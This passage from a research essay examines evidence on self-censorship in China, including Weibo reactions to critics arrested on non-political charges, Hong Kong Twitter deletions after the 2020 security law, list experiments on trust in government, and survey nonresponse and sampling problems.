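The pilots' evidence on compliance doesn't directly show whether people censored themselves. A person can start obeying everyday rules and still complain about officials online, or break minor rules while keeping quiet about politics. Self-censorship could also last longer than other forms of compliance, because people who break a small rule without being punished learn something about the risk, while people who never post about politics don't.

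Because the effect of monitoring fades, a study's result depends on when the study takes place. Suppose new monitoring makes 20 people in 100 stop discussing local officials, and 15 of them start again within a year. A researcher who studies only the first two weeks will correctly report an effect of 20 people for that period, and one who starts a year later will correctly report an effect of five.

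### Critics arrested for other crimes

Punishment can change too. After police arrested the environmental volunteer Zhang Wenbin on suspicion of extortion, people who knew about Zhang's campaigning had to decide whether the charge was genuine. In *Disguised Repression*, Pan, Xu and Xu (2025) use the title term for charging critics with offences unrelated to their politics. The charge may be true, but the repression is disguised because the authorities punish the critic for something else, often an offence they usually tolerate.

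The researchers first ran an online experiment with 1,065 people in China in 2022. Everyone read a well-known but unnamed person's criticism of the government. Some also read that this person had received three years in prison, either for spreading harmful information, for tax evasion, or for soliciting prostitutes and group sex.

People had less sympathy for the critic when the charge was non-political than when it was spreading harmful information. They also considered the critic less moral and the arrest more reasonable, and were less willing to support the critic on social media. Non-political charges can therefore reduce online support without frightening anyone, because people may sincerely lose respect for someone they believe cheated on their taxes.

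The evidence that the charges made people censor themselves is much weaker. At the end, participants responded to five criticisms of government policies, and the researchers counted rejecting a criticism as self-censorship. None of the charges had a clear effect on participants as a whole. Pan and colleagues had predicted an effect among critics with less strict moral standards, who might have more to hide. Among these 307 people, the prostitution charge increased rejection of the criticisms, but the tax charge had no clear effect.

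Pan and colleagues made 15 such comparisons, and only this one passed the usual 5% test. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. They had predicted the group in advance, which makes the finding more credible, but they call it only suggestive. Participants who rejected the criticism may also have sincerely disagreed with it.

The second part of the study concerns a real crackdown between August and December 2013, when the authorities arrested many prominent online critics in a campaign against rumours. Pan and colleagues identified 28 people arrested before or during the campaign. Police accused 17 of political crimes, such as gathering crowds to disrupt public order, and 11 of other crimes, including extortion in three cases. One of the 11 was Charles Xue, an investor with more than 10 million Weibo followers, whom police accused of soliciting prostitutes.

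The researchers analysed 13.7 million Weibo posts that mentioned these critics. After the crackdown, mentions of the people accused of non-political crimes fell sharply, while mentions of those accused of political crimes rose. Software also classified what the posts said about them:

- **Non-political charges:** supportive posts fell from 40% to 28%, and hostile ones rose from 16% to 51%.
- **Political charges:** supportive posts rose from 42% to 58%, and hostile ones fell from 21% to 19%.

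Posts about the critics accused of non-political crimes may have become more hostile partly because other people stopped posting, since mentions of these critics fell sharply. Suppose there were 100 posts about them before their arrest, 40 supportive and 16 hostile. If the hostile writers carried on as before and nobody changed their mind, silence alone could produce the new percentages, provided that 31 of the 40 supportive posts and most of the neutral ones disappeared. The experiment suggests that changed opinions also account for part of the shift.

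Weibo also banned the critics' accounts, which removed posts that others would have shared, and it censored discussion of the arrests. The archive was updated daily, so it missed posts that censors removed within hours. Pan and colleagues could not tell how much of the fall came from bans, censorship, a loss of support or self-censorship. The critics accused of non-political crimes also tended to be more famous, so their supporters may have differed from the start.

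### Hong Kong after the National Security Law

Deletion is less of a problem on a platform that Chinese censors don't control. On 30 June 2020, China's legislature imposed a law on Hong Kong that banned secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. Police arrested at least 100 people under it in the first six months, and at least 24 of the arrests involved charges over speech. Wang and Mayer (2022) studied what Hong Kong users did on Twitter, now X, after the law was imposed, in *Self-Censorship Under Law*.

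The researchers took 2019 tweets that others had archived and later checked whether the tweets and accounts were still available. They did the same for users in other cities and for a random sample of Twitter users who gave a location.

| | Hong Kong | Taipei | New York | Tokyo | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets deleted from accounts still public | 34.1% | 33.9% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 15.0% |
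| Accounts made private | 8.9% | 11.1% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Accounts deleted | 14.9% | 11.9% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Wang and Mayer emphasise that Hong Kong users deleted their tweets more than twice as often as the random sample. But users in New York, who had little reason to fear the law, also deleted theirs almost twice as often as the random sample. Hong Kong's rate was only 5.5 percentage points higher than New York's and was level with Taipei's. Most of the gap between Hong Kong and the random sample therefore probably reflects differences between the samples.

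Wang and Mayer suggest that people in Taiwan may also have been afraid, since the law covers acts committed abroad and some Taiwanese people travel to China. If so, Taipei can't serve as a comparison city unaffected by the law. If people in Taipei instead delete many tweets for other reasons, the law may have had little effect on deletions in either place.

By the time of the check, about 36% of Hong Kong tweets with politically sensitive keywords were unavailable, compared with 56% of all Hong Kong tweets in the sample. If people had mainly been removing dangerous posts, the sensitive tweets would probably have disappeared at a higher rate than tweets overall. However, a larger share of sensitive tweets had disappeared in Hong Kong than in New York or Tokyo.

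The evidence that people avoided certain topics is stronger. Wang and Mayer collected about 7 million tweets by 1,500 Hong Kong users from 2019 to mid-2022 and searched them for political terms that mainland chat apps had censored and for related local hashtags. Tweets containing these terms or hashtags became more common until the law took effect, then declined steadily and never returned to their earlier level. Tweets about games, music, food and travel held steady as a share of the total, so people had not simply become less active on Twitter.

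Tweets about Covid-19 also kept declining, even during Hong Kong's huge outbreak in March 2022. In the comparison sample, such tweets generally rose and fell with infections. Hong Kong users may have come to see the pandemic as political, or they may just have grown tired of it.

The largest weakness is that the comparison starts in 2019, when huge protests filled Hong Kong's streets, so people would probably have tweeted less about politics two years later even without the law. The pandemic also made it harder to protest. But the slow end of the protests doesn't explain as well why political tweets rose again in the summer of 2020 and then dropped very quickly after the law took effect.

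Wang and Mayer collected these tweets in August 2022, so they also missed users who had deleted their accounts, made them private or removed Hong Kong from their profile after moving abroad. Losing frightened users would make the decline look smaller than it was. So would deleted tweets from 2019, because their absence makes the earlier period look less political than it was.

Wang and Mayer cite an earlier study that found similar changes in Turkey after the failed coup of 2016, when the police arrested many people over their posts. In both places, people changed what they wrote on a foreign platform that the local police could read but not edit. This is better evidence of fear than a fall in posts on Weibo, where a filter may have removed them. However, it is evidence about law rather than AI, because the law changed the penalties for speech and the police needed no new software to read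 public tweets.

### Why these studies don't isolate AI

Before-and-after comparisons work best over short periods, when fewer other events could explain the result. Even so, the May Day holiday began two days after Weibo introduced its tags, and people may comment differently on holiday. Over two years, as in Hong Kong, protests end, people emigrate and platforms lose users. But researchers need a longer period to see whether people get used to monitoring.

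The effect of AI is even harder to isolate. Weibo didn't need AI to work out a user's province from an IP address, and the 2013 crackdown relied on arrests and publicity. A surveillance project may bring cameras, software, extra staff and official announcements to a neighbourhood at the same time, so residents could be reacting to any of them.

Users usually can't see a change in monitoring software. If a platform replaces its word lists with a language model and tells nobody, people will at first write as they did before. They may become more careful only after the new software deletes their posts or their friends' posts. If the platform instead announces a powerful new system, people may become careful at once, even if the system barely works. To separate the effect of the software from the effect of the announcement, a researcher would need some users who get only the software and others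 who get only the announcement.

The draft law on cyberbullying could provide a partial test, because it would require platforms to build automated detection systems. If it passes, platforms will probably install the systems at different times, so researchers could compare platforms that have them with platforms that don't. But everyone would hear about the law at about the same time, and the threat of fines might lead every platform to delete more. A fall in angry posts could then come from better software, stricter companies or more cautious users.

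## Asking about support for the government without exposing the respondent

Someone who comments on Weibo has to worry about strangers, employers and the police. A survey may feel safer. In surveys, people in China express more trust in their government than people in most other countries do. In the 2018 World Values Survey, 94.6% of respondents in China said they had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, compares this with 33% in the United States, 31% in France and 29% in Britain. Harvard University's Ash Center, which has surveyed people in China since 2003, found that 93% were satisfied with the national government in its latest year of data.

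When a survey finds high approval of the government, nearly everyone may approve, or many people may prefer not to tell a stranger that they don't. Repeating the question cannot settle this, because anyone who hid an opinion the first time has the same reason to hide it again. Researchers have therefore turned to list experiments, in which people report only how many items on a list apply to them.

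### Counting without telling

In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2023) asked one group of people in China how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group, chosen at random, saw the same four items plus the central government.

If Lin trusts neighbours, colleagues and the central government, Lin's answer to the longer list is "three", and nobody can tell which three Lin means. For the sample as a whole, the estimate is:

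**share who trust the government = average count with the government on the list − average count without it**

In an invented survey of 2,000 people, the 1,000 who see the short list trust 2.10 items on average, and the 1,000 who see the long list, which adds the government, trust 2.70. Random assignment should make the two groups trust about the same number of neighbours, colleagues, drug users and police. The extra 0.60 therefore comes from the government, which means 60% of people trust it.

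That estimate has a wide margin of error. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 0.045. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 51% to 69%. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points.

A list experiment gives a noisier estimate than a direct question because only half the sample sees the sensitive item and the harmless items add their own variation. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, calculate that under typical conditions a list estimate has about 14 times the variance of a direct one, so a researcher would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of asking 2,000 people directly. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one of them,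 roughly halves the variance.

A list can remove the bias in people's answers and still give a less accurate estimate. With 1,000 respondents, it is the better choice only if direct answers are wrong by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, which slightly corrects the published figure. A survey of that size has an 80% chance of detecting that people are hiding something only if the gap between the direct and list results is at least 16 points.

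### When the count gives people away

The method assumes that people count the sensitive item honestly once the list protects them, and that adding it doesn't change how they count the other items. Lin might trust the police when they appear beside drug users, but see them as part of the state when the list also includes the central government. The difference between the groups would then include changed answers about the police.

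The long list also doesn't protect everyone. If a person trusts nothing on it, the truthful answer is "zero", which reveals distrust of the government. This is called a floor effect. A frightened person might say "one" instead, which makes the government look more popular than it is. A ceiling effect occurs when someone agrees with every item and so reveals agreement with the sensitive one. This is harmless when the question is about trust, but it matters for a statement such as "I would not protest because I am afraid", where agreeing is the risky answer.

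*When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) describes a way to check for this by looking at people who answer one below the maximum, since some of them may be avoiding the answer that would expose them. It is better to choose items so that few people will accept all of them or reject all of them, which is why drug users appear on a list about trust. In Nicholson and Huang's short lists, no more than 5.5% of people gave the lowest or the highest answer, so floor and ceiling effects could have shifted their results only slightly.

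A person can also be exposed if others already know their answers to the harmless items. If Lin's list includes attending a sports match every week, a ticketing app may have a record of whether Lin does. Anyone who knew all of Lin's harmless answers could subtract them from the count and work out the sensitive one. A vaguer statement, such as being a sports fan, is safer because no record can confirm it.

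### What the lists found in China

Dai (2014) ran an early list experiment in Beijing and concluded that people there censored their opinions. The table gives the main results of several larger studies that followed, with the gap in percentage points. The figures for Tang, for Li, Shi and Zhu, and for the 2019 article by Robinson and Tannenberg come from summaries by Nicholson and Huang and by Hickel. For Li, Shi and Zhu and for Robinson and Tannenberg, the direct figure is the list figure plus the reported gap. Hickel also cites the study by Carter, Carter and Schick, which used two online surveys of about 2,000 people each.

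| Study | Survey | What people trust or support | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | 2012–13, face-to-face, national | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li, Lü and colleagues (2026) | 2015 list and 2014 direct question, face-to-face, national | County or district officials | 37.8% | 23.4% | 14 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online, published 2018 | National leaders | 90% | 62% | 28 |
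| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online, published 2019 | National government | 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | 2018, online | Central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 14 |
| | | Local government | 72.3% | 67.0% | 5 |
| | | Ending the presidential term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% | 23 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | 2020, online | Xi Jinping's leadership | about 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
| | | China's system of government as the best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

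Every list estimate is lower than the direct one, which is also the usual pattern elsewhere. Blair and colleagues combined 21 list experiments on support for authoritarian governments and found that people overstated their support by 14 points on average. They expected about half of all such studies to find a gap between 4.5 and 24 points, so the larger Chinese gaps are high but not extraordinary.

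Some of these numbers have changed between versions. Robinson and Tannenberg's 2018 working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, reported gaps of 16 to 22 points on four measures of support. Nicholson and Huang cite a larger gap, 25 points, from the published article. The article on the 2020 surveys gives two averages for the same gap, 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. Its results for individual questions fit the larger number better.

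Nicholson and Huang's estimates in the table have very wide intervals, partly because the researchers weighted their sample to resemble China's internet users. The list estimate of trust in the central government ranges from 56% to 97%. The direct figure of 90.4% lies inside that range, so chance could explain the whole gap between the two. Their evidence is stronger on the presidential term limit, which China's legislature had abolished a month before the survey began. The list estimate of support for the change among people who took a side ranges from 17.5% to 56.5%, which is below the 59.6% who openly said they supported it.

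### Why the gaps differ

The wording of a question can matter more than whether researchers hide the answer. Nicholson and Huang asked directly whether people trusted their municipal or county government to do what is right, and 72% said they did. *The shadow of social desirability bias*, by Li, Lü and colleagues, used a national survey that asked people to rate county or district officials from zero to ten. It counted six or more as trust, and 38% gave such a rating. The two direct results differ by 34 percentage points, about as much as the largest gap in the table. Some of that difference reflects different samples and years, but people may also trust an institution while distrusting the officials who run it.

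The gap also depends on the cut-off of six. Counting five as trust too would raise the direct figure and widen the gap, while starting at seven would narrow it. Li, Lü and colleagues were less interested in the level of trust than in what explains it, and they warn that the two surveys may not be directly comparable. Their list nevertheless gives the most precise estimate in the table. It covered 12,156 people, and its interval of 18.4% to 28.4% is well below the direct figure.

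Trust is also different from support. A person can trust the central government to build railways and run schools but think that a president should leave office after ten years. The claim that China's system is the best one can think of is even stronger, and someone who admires another country's system might reject that claim without opposing their own government.

The two smallest gaps for the national government are Tang's 4 points, from a face-to-face survey, and Nicholson and Huang's 14, from an online one. Online samples in China tend to be younger and better educated than the population. Online respondents may feel freer than those facing an interviewer, or may worry more about leaving a digital record. In face-to-face interviews, some people count the items on their fingers, which can show the interviewer which ones they chose. Critics of Tang's list also object that some of its harmless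 items were too easy to check. Both problems would discourage honest answers and make a gap look smaller.

But the studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Tang's list estimate of 88% is well within Nicholson and Huang's interval. Nicholson and Huang suggest that actual trust may have fallen somewhat between the two surveys, and that the question may have become more sensitive. Either is possible, but their interval is 40 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish a real change from noise.

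### The case that support is mostly real

Measured support is lower with lists than with direct questions, but most people in these studies still trust the central government or its leaders. Hickel puts the list estimates from the online studies at 62% to 77%, which is higher than the figures from direct questions in most rich democracies. The list estimates would have to overstate support by a wide margin for China's government to be as unpopular as those of France or Britain.

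People in China also criticise parts of the state when researchers ask them directly. In the survey that Li, Lü and colleagues used, more than six in ten people rated local officials five or less in face-to-face interviews. People too frightened to criticise anyone would not answer like this. However, it is safer to complain about a county official than about Xi, so these answers are limited evidence that people would be frank about him.

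The best reason to doubt the large gaps comes from Russia. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) used lists of politicians to measure support for Vladimir Putin. In 2015, about 86% of people said they supported him when asked directly, and the lists gave around 80%. By March 2021 the direct figure was 63%, while two lists gave 40% and 44%. The wider gap does not necessarily mean that a fifth of Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

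The researchers then ran the same kind of experiment, but asked about people whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear. The lists used for this are called placebo lists, because fear can't easily explain a gap on them.

| Person | When | Direct | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro, late leader of Cuba | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, late Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
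| Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate for president | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Vladimir Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Fidel Castro | June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

The gap for Castro in 2021 was about as large as the gap for Putin. Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the list's length. When they replaced the other politicians on the list with everyday statements, the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some exaggeration.

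The Castro result matters for China because a gap of 25 points would otherwise look like widespread fear. The article on the 2020 surveys describes concealment in China as nearly three times as common as in Russia, but its Russian figure is from 2015. Russian lists from 2020 to 2022 produced gaps close to the Chinese ones. A placebo list in China, perhaps about a foreign singer or a long-dead emperor, would show how much of the gap has nothing to do with politics.

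Careless answers could also create a gap. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four. The difference is 0.5, so random answers pull every estimate towards 50%. If half of all respondents answered this way, true support of 90% would appear as 70%.

The 2020 surveys included a check on this. They asked people directly about three harmless matters, such as whether they enjoyed hiking, and later put the same matters on a list. About half the respondents failed the check, which is a worrying share, but leaving them out hardly changed the results. Random answers also can't explain the whole gap between the direct and list results. In June, 86% called China's system the best when asked directly. If half the respondents had answered the list at random, the list estimate would have been about 68%, but it was just over 50%.

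*Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025), which reviews surveys in authoritarian countries, concludes that people may conceal their opinions less than scholars commonly assume, and that ordinary questions can sometimes work better than lists. This seems a fair warning against treating every gap as hidden opposition, but it doesn't establish that the figure of over 90% from direct questions is correct.

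### The case that the lists still overstate it

The researchers who ran the 2020 surveys conclude the opposite. They used lists to estimate support at between 50% and 70%, and they consider even this an upper limit because people who expect surveillance may not trust a list. Someone who notices Xi Jinping's name among three bland statements can guess what the survey is about, and the safest response is to count Xi whatever they think of him. If ten in every hundred respondents count him without supporting him, true support of 55% appears as 65%.

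The surveys offer some indirect evidence that people may hide their views even when answering from a list. Estimated support was highest for the statement that named Xi, a little lower for the government's work and lowest for the system of government. The researchers suggest that people may have hidden their views most when the statement was most clearly about the leadership. But people may simply like Xi more than the system. Support followed the same order when people were asked directly, from 94% for Xi to 86% for the system in June. Agreeing with the statement about the system also required a stronger commitment.

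Who is missing from these surveys may matter more than how the questions are asked. A private company recruited the participants online, and if the most frightened critics never joined its panel, no method of asking can reveal their opinions.

Artificial deflation can hide real fear as well as create a false appearance of it. In Russia, support for the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny was roughly the same, at about 20%, whether measured by lists or by direct questions. Yet some people probably hesitated to admit supporting someone the state had just imprisoned. Frye and colleagues point out that if their lists undercounted support for Navalny as they did for Castro, true support may have been considerably higher.

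The range of 50% to 70% is not strictly an upper limit, because the errors run in both directions. Distrust of the list makes support look higher, undercounting makes it look lower, and nobody has measured either error in China. A majority probably trusts the central government, but a smaller one than direct surveys suggest. The evidence for majority support is weaker on the system of government, and weaker still on the removal of term limits.

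Sincere support can also depend on censorship. People who have never read about a scandal, or have seen only the official account of it, may honestly trust the officials responsible. A list experiment would count this trust as genuine because these people aren't hiding anything. Finding out how people would judge the government with full information requires a different kind of study, such as the experiment that gave students in Beijing access to uncensored news.

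### Fear or politeness

Even if a placebo list had ruled out counting errors and a gap of 15 points remained, people might have exaggerated their support for reasons other than fear of the state. Blair and colleagues argue that a question produces this kind of bias only when respondents think of someone who could learn their answer, prefers a particular answer and could make them suffer for giving another. That person may be a police officer, a parent in the next room or the interviewer, and the consequence may be no more than embarrassment.

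In China, norms of deference to authority could make it seem rude as well as dangerous to express distrust of the central government. Nicholson and Huang tested this by measuring self-monitoring, the degree to which people adjust their behaviour to make a good impression. If politeness matters, strong self-monitors should exaggerate more. They did when asked about trust in the central government, but not clearly when asked about trust in local government or about the term limit. Nicholson and Huang conclude that fear is probably the main cause of exaggeration, and that politeness adds to it when the question concerns the central government.

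The test is better at detecting politeness than fear. Nicholson and Huang infer fear mainly from the cases in which self-monitoring made no difference, rather than measuring it, and errors in counting could produce the same pattern. Self-monitoring may itself reflect fear as well as politeness in a country where a bad impression can have consequences. Someone who carefully watches what colleagues think may be polite, or may remember a colleague whom the police called in.

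Other researchers have looked for fear more directly. Hickel describes three such studies:

- **A Party sponsor:** Lei and Lü (2017) told a random group of respondents that the Communist Party had sponsored the survey. These people did not report significantly more trust in the political system than the others, and they did not skip significantly more questions.
- **An unrelated advertisement:** Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018) reminded people of the central government before they judged a non-political advertisement. They found no sign that the reminder had made people fearful.
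- **Quick associations:** Huang, Intawan and Nicholson (2022) used an implicit association test, which measures how fast people pair the government with good or bad words. Trust measured this way was similar to the trust that people stated openly.

Hickel takes these results to mean that people in China don't seem to censor themselves out of fear. The results do count against the idea that ordinary respondents are terrified of every survey. But the first two studies, like the reminders of surveillance discussed earlier, can't detect caution that people already felt. The third test could be detecting sincere trust, but people could also learn to associate the government with good words from years of cheerful news or from a habit of caution that has become automatic.

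When the researchers asked directly in June 2020, 64% of people said they would not join a protest, and only 8% of those, or about 5% of all respondents, gave fear of the consequences as the reason. When the researchers instead put the statement that they would not protest because they were afraid on a list, nearly 40% seemed to agree with it.

This is the most striking evidence that fear is common and that people conceal it. Politeness can't easily explain it, although some people may be embarrassed to admit they are afraid. The figure itself is less certain. Random answers raise low estimates as well as lowering high ones, and if half the respondents had answered at random, a true share of 5% would have appeared as about 28%. The statement also combines two claims, so someone who would never protest might agree with it without thinking hard about the reason. A person can sincerely support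 the government and still be afraid to protest against one of its policies, so the 40% are not all hidden opponents.

### Whether people who expect surveillance trust a list

A list question reassures respondents only if they believe that giving a count hides their answer. A statistician can easily see that it does, but a respondent who gets an unfamiliar question about Xi or the government on a phone registered under their real name may wonder why anyone would ask it in such a strange way.

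Such suspicion has some basis, because a survey can collect more than the answers. The 2020 surveys recorded no names or email addresses, but the researchers used internet addresses to place each respondent in one of about 3,000 counties. Most counties have more than 100,000 residents, so the county alone could not identify anybody. But respondents can't check what the survey company or the network operator keeps.

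People have to take a stranger's word that their answers are safe, as with the promise of encryption in Kazakhstan. Li, Lü and colleagues warn that some respondents may see the purpose of a list and still withhold the truth, while others may misunderstand the instructions.

None of the Chinese studies in the table varied AI monitoring, or compared people who expected software to read their answers with people who did not. The gap for national government or its leaders was 4 points in 2012–13 and between 14 and 29 points in the online studies published from 2018 onwards. Digital surveillance expanded over those years, which could have widened the gap, but so could the move from face-to-face interviews to online panels, or the changes to the questions and the harmless items.

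A better test would remind a random half of respondents that software can analyse what they write online, then give everyone both a direct question and a list. If the reminder raised support only in the direct answers, the list would appear to protect people. If it raised support on the list as well, people would appear not to trust the method. Noise would again be a problem. Blair and colleagues calculate that a survey of 2,000 people can reliably detect a difference between two groups' list results only if the difference exceeds 20 points. Detecting an effect as small as the one in Kazakhstan with a list would require a far larger sample.

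## Refusals, comparisons between groups, and questions that seem harmless

A list experiment needs a specially designed survey and thousands of respondents. Ordinary surveys already record how many people skip each question or answer "don't know", which is a clue that's easier to obtain. Rory Truex and Xiaoxiao Shen used it to build an index of self-censorship that they could compare across countries.

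### Who skips which question

Shen and Truex used the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in about 100 countries. They chose three questions about the regime, on confidence in the government, democracy and respect for human rights. They also chose three with little political risk, on trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in the television industry. For each country, they calculated:

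**index = average share who skip the regime questions − average share who skip the other questions**

If 14% of people skip the questions about the regime and 4% skip the other questions, the index is 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes people who skip all kinds of questions because they are tired or have no opinion.

The average was 2.2 points in authoritarian countries and 1.4 in full democracies, and most authoritarian countries had scores similar to those of democracies. China was an exception, with some of the highest scores in the surveys of 2001, 2007 and 2012. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) estimates that roughly 10% of people there are uncomfortable revealing in surveys what they think of the regime.

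The index may be high for reasons other than fear. It is harder to judge how democratic a country is than how satisfied you are with your life, so some people may skip the question about democracy because they don't know what to say. In China, women, older people, villagers, people with less education and people outside the Party skipped more of the regime questions. They may have had less protection if an answer caused trouble, or less practice in discussing politics. Across authoritarian countries, the index was lower where voters elected the leader. It was not clearly higher where repression was worse, but the most repressive governments, such as North Korea's, don't allow the survey.

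A low score is even harder to interpret, because respondents can give a false answer instead of skipping the question. With an interviewer sitting in the living room, Lin may feel that refusing to rate the government is more revealing than giving it eight out of ten. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who warns that some Chinese respondents treat a survey like an exam and try to guess the standard answer. Those respondents would probably skip few questions.

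Li and colleagues, whose list experiment measured trust in county officials, reviewed earlier studies and found that better-educated and richer people skip sensitive questions less often but exaggerate their support more. So the groups with the most reassuring scores on the index may be hiding their views in another way. Chinese respondents born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skipped about as few questions as people in Western democracies. They may have been frank, or just better at giving the expected answer.

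Skipped questions alone can't explain why support is so high. Suppose 10 people in 100 don't answer and 81 of the other 90 say they trust the government, so the published figure is 90%. The true figure would be 81% if all ten who didn't answer distrust the government, and 91% if they all trust it. It could be much lower than 81% only if people gave false answers or the survey missed many critics altogether.

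### When one group hides more than another

Researchers often care less about the level of trust than about what raises or lowers it. Li and colleagues argue that exaggeration matters for this purpose too, because some groups may exaggerate their trust more than others, which distorts comparisons between them.

In an invented county, 60% of people without a degree trust the government, compared with 50% of graduates, so the true difference is −10 points. The table shows what a survey would find if some people who distrust the government said they trusted it.

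| Share of distrustful people who hide it | Reported trust, no degree | Reported trust, graduates | Apparent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 50% | −10 points |
| Half of each group | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Half of those without a degree, a tenth of graduates | 80% | 55% | −25 points |
| A tenth of those without a degree, half of graduates | 64% | 75% | +11 points |

If graduates hide their distrust of the government more often than other people do, education can appear to increase trust when it actually reduces it. Even if both groups hide distrust at the same rate, the measured difference between them is smaller than the real one, because graduates have more distrust to hide. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the bias.

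Comparisons between people who follow different media have the same problem. In Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance increased refusals much more among people who followed foreign media than among those who didn't, so differences in the opinions these groups express may partly reflect differences in caution.

Researchers could correct for this if they knew who exaggerates, but the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed have conflicting findings, especially about age. Their own paper is also inconsistent. They describe people with urban registration as more likely to falsify their answers, but when predicting the bias, they assume that rural residents are more likely to do so.

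Li and colleagues then tested whether social benefits had made people trust county officials more. China's government greatly expanded health insurance and pensions from the early 2000s, and many scholars believe such programmes win it support. The researchers compared 14,368 people who rated officials directly in a 2014 survey with 12,156 who answered a list question in a 2015 survey. Both groups lived in the same 74 prefectures, each about the size of a large city and its surroundings.

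In the direct answers, people with health insurance, a pension or a place in the new rural pension scheme trusted officials more than people without them. Another survey in 2016 gave the same result. In the list answers, the difference was close to zero for both kinds of pension and slightly negative for health insurance, though chance could explain the negative result. People in richer households trusted officials less, a statistically significant difference. An official who saw only the direct answers would have concluded that spending on these benefits had increased trust.

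Lists give noisy results, so a study can easily miss a real effect. Li and colleagues reply that their estimates were near zero or negative, so greater precision would probably not have revealed a large positive effect. But they found that direct answers exceeded list answers by similar amounts in most of the social groups they examined. If everyone exaggerates by the same number of points, comparisons between groups remain accurate. The explanation therefore works only if people with benefits exaggerate more than people without them, perhaps because they feel grateful or fear losing the benefit. The study doesn't establish whether either reason is correct.

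Li and colleagues also checked the effect of the rural pension scheme using only direct answers. They compared the same people over time, counties that joined the scheme at different dates, and people just above and below the qualifying age of 60. All three methods gave an effect close to zero, as the list had. Matching recipients with similar people who had no pension did not remove the apparent gain in trust.

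These methods also remove many ordinary differences between recipients and other people, so the fact that they agree with the list results doesn't prove that anyone gave false answers. But the list results came from comparing recipients with non-recipients at a single time, and they still showed no gain in trust. That is easier to explain if recipients exaggerated their trust when asked directly.

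Comparing the same person's answers over time works only if that person's exaggeration stays constant. If Lin overstates trust in the government by two points in both surveys, the exaggeration cancels out. But if new monitoring leads Lin to overstate it by three points in the second survey, reported trust rises by one point although Lin's opinion hasn't changed. A researcher studying the effect of monitoring could wrongly conclude that it had made the government more popular.

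### Who gets asked

The best surveys interview people face to face in randomly chosen homes. In the 2000s, researchers used satellite positioning to reach people whom other methods missed. Chinese and foreign universities often worked together, and Truex writes that the questionnaires needed substantial government support. If officials won't accept a question, it is never asked and nobody can refuse to answer it, so any later analysis of refusals, including Shen and Truex's index, will miss the risk that made the question unacceptable.

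Over the past decade, large international projects of this kind have become harder to arrange, and more researchers have turned to online panels, whose members usually answer for money. These panels overrepresent young, urban and educated people, and often Party members. Some participants rush through the questions, and some are bots. Truex heard one senior scholar argue that such surveys were no longer worth conducting, but thinks researchers can still learn something from them if they treat the results sceptically.

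Researchers can correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. If a survey had five villagers over 70 but should have had 100, each of the five would count twenty times, and so would any careless answer one of them gave.

Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing altogether. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs. Together they make up little more than 1% of China's population, so their absence hardly changes a national average. But it means researchers can learn almost nothing from surveys about the opinions of some of the most heavily monitored people in the country.

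A huge sample isn't necessarily representative. Truex describes a study by Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu that used 460,532 responses to a popular online quiz about political values. People chose to take the quiz, so they may have been more interested in politics than others. Refusals to take part in surveys cause a similar problem. In Xu's experiment on university surveillance, about half of the students assistants approached agreed to answer, and nobody knows how cautious the others were.

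Researchers still survey people in mainland China on politically sensitive subjects. According to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026), pollsters questioned 2,506 adults there about Taiwan and trade between late October 2025 and early January 2026, in a survey they repeat twice a year. Most respondents said that if China had to use force to stop Taiwan declaring independence, they would prefer economic sanctions or limited attacks on offshore islands to a full-scale war. People can answer these questions without judging Xi or the Party.

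Truex has never heard of anyone in China getting into trouble over a survey answer. But respondents may not know this, and someone who has read about detentions over Weibo posts has little reason to assume a survey is different.

### Attitudes to AI

Few people would expect trouble with the police for disliking AI, so polls about it might seem to avoid these problems. People in China give some of the most favourable answers in the world. The polling company Ipsos (2026) found that 77% of its respondents there expected greater use of AI to improve the economy, compared with 65% in India. In Australia and New Zealand, more respondents expected harm than benefit.

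In Ipsos's 2025 poll, cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80% of Chinese respondents expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and 78% expected it to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide. Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, an essay on Chinese attitudes to technology, reports that more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% in the United States. KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries led by the University of Melbourne, found that 93% of employees in China intentionally used AI at work.

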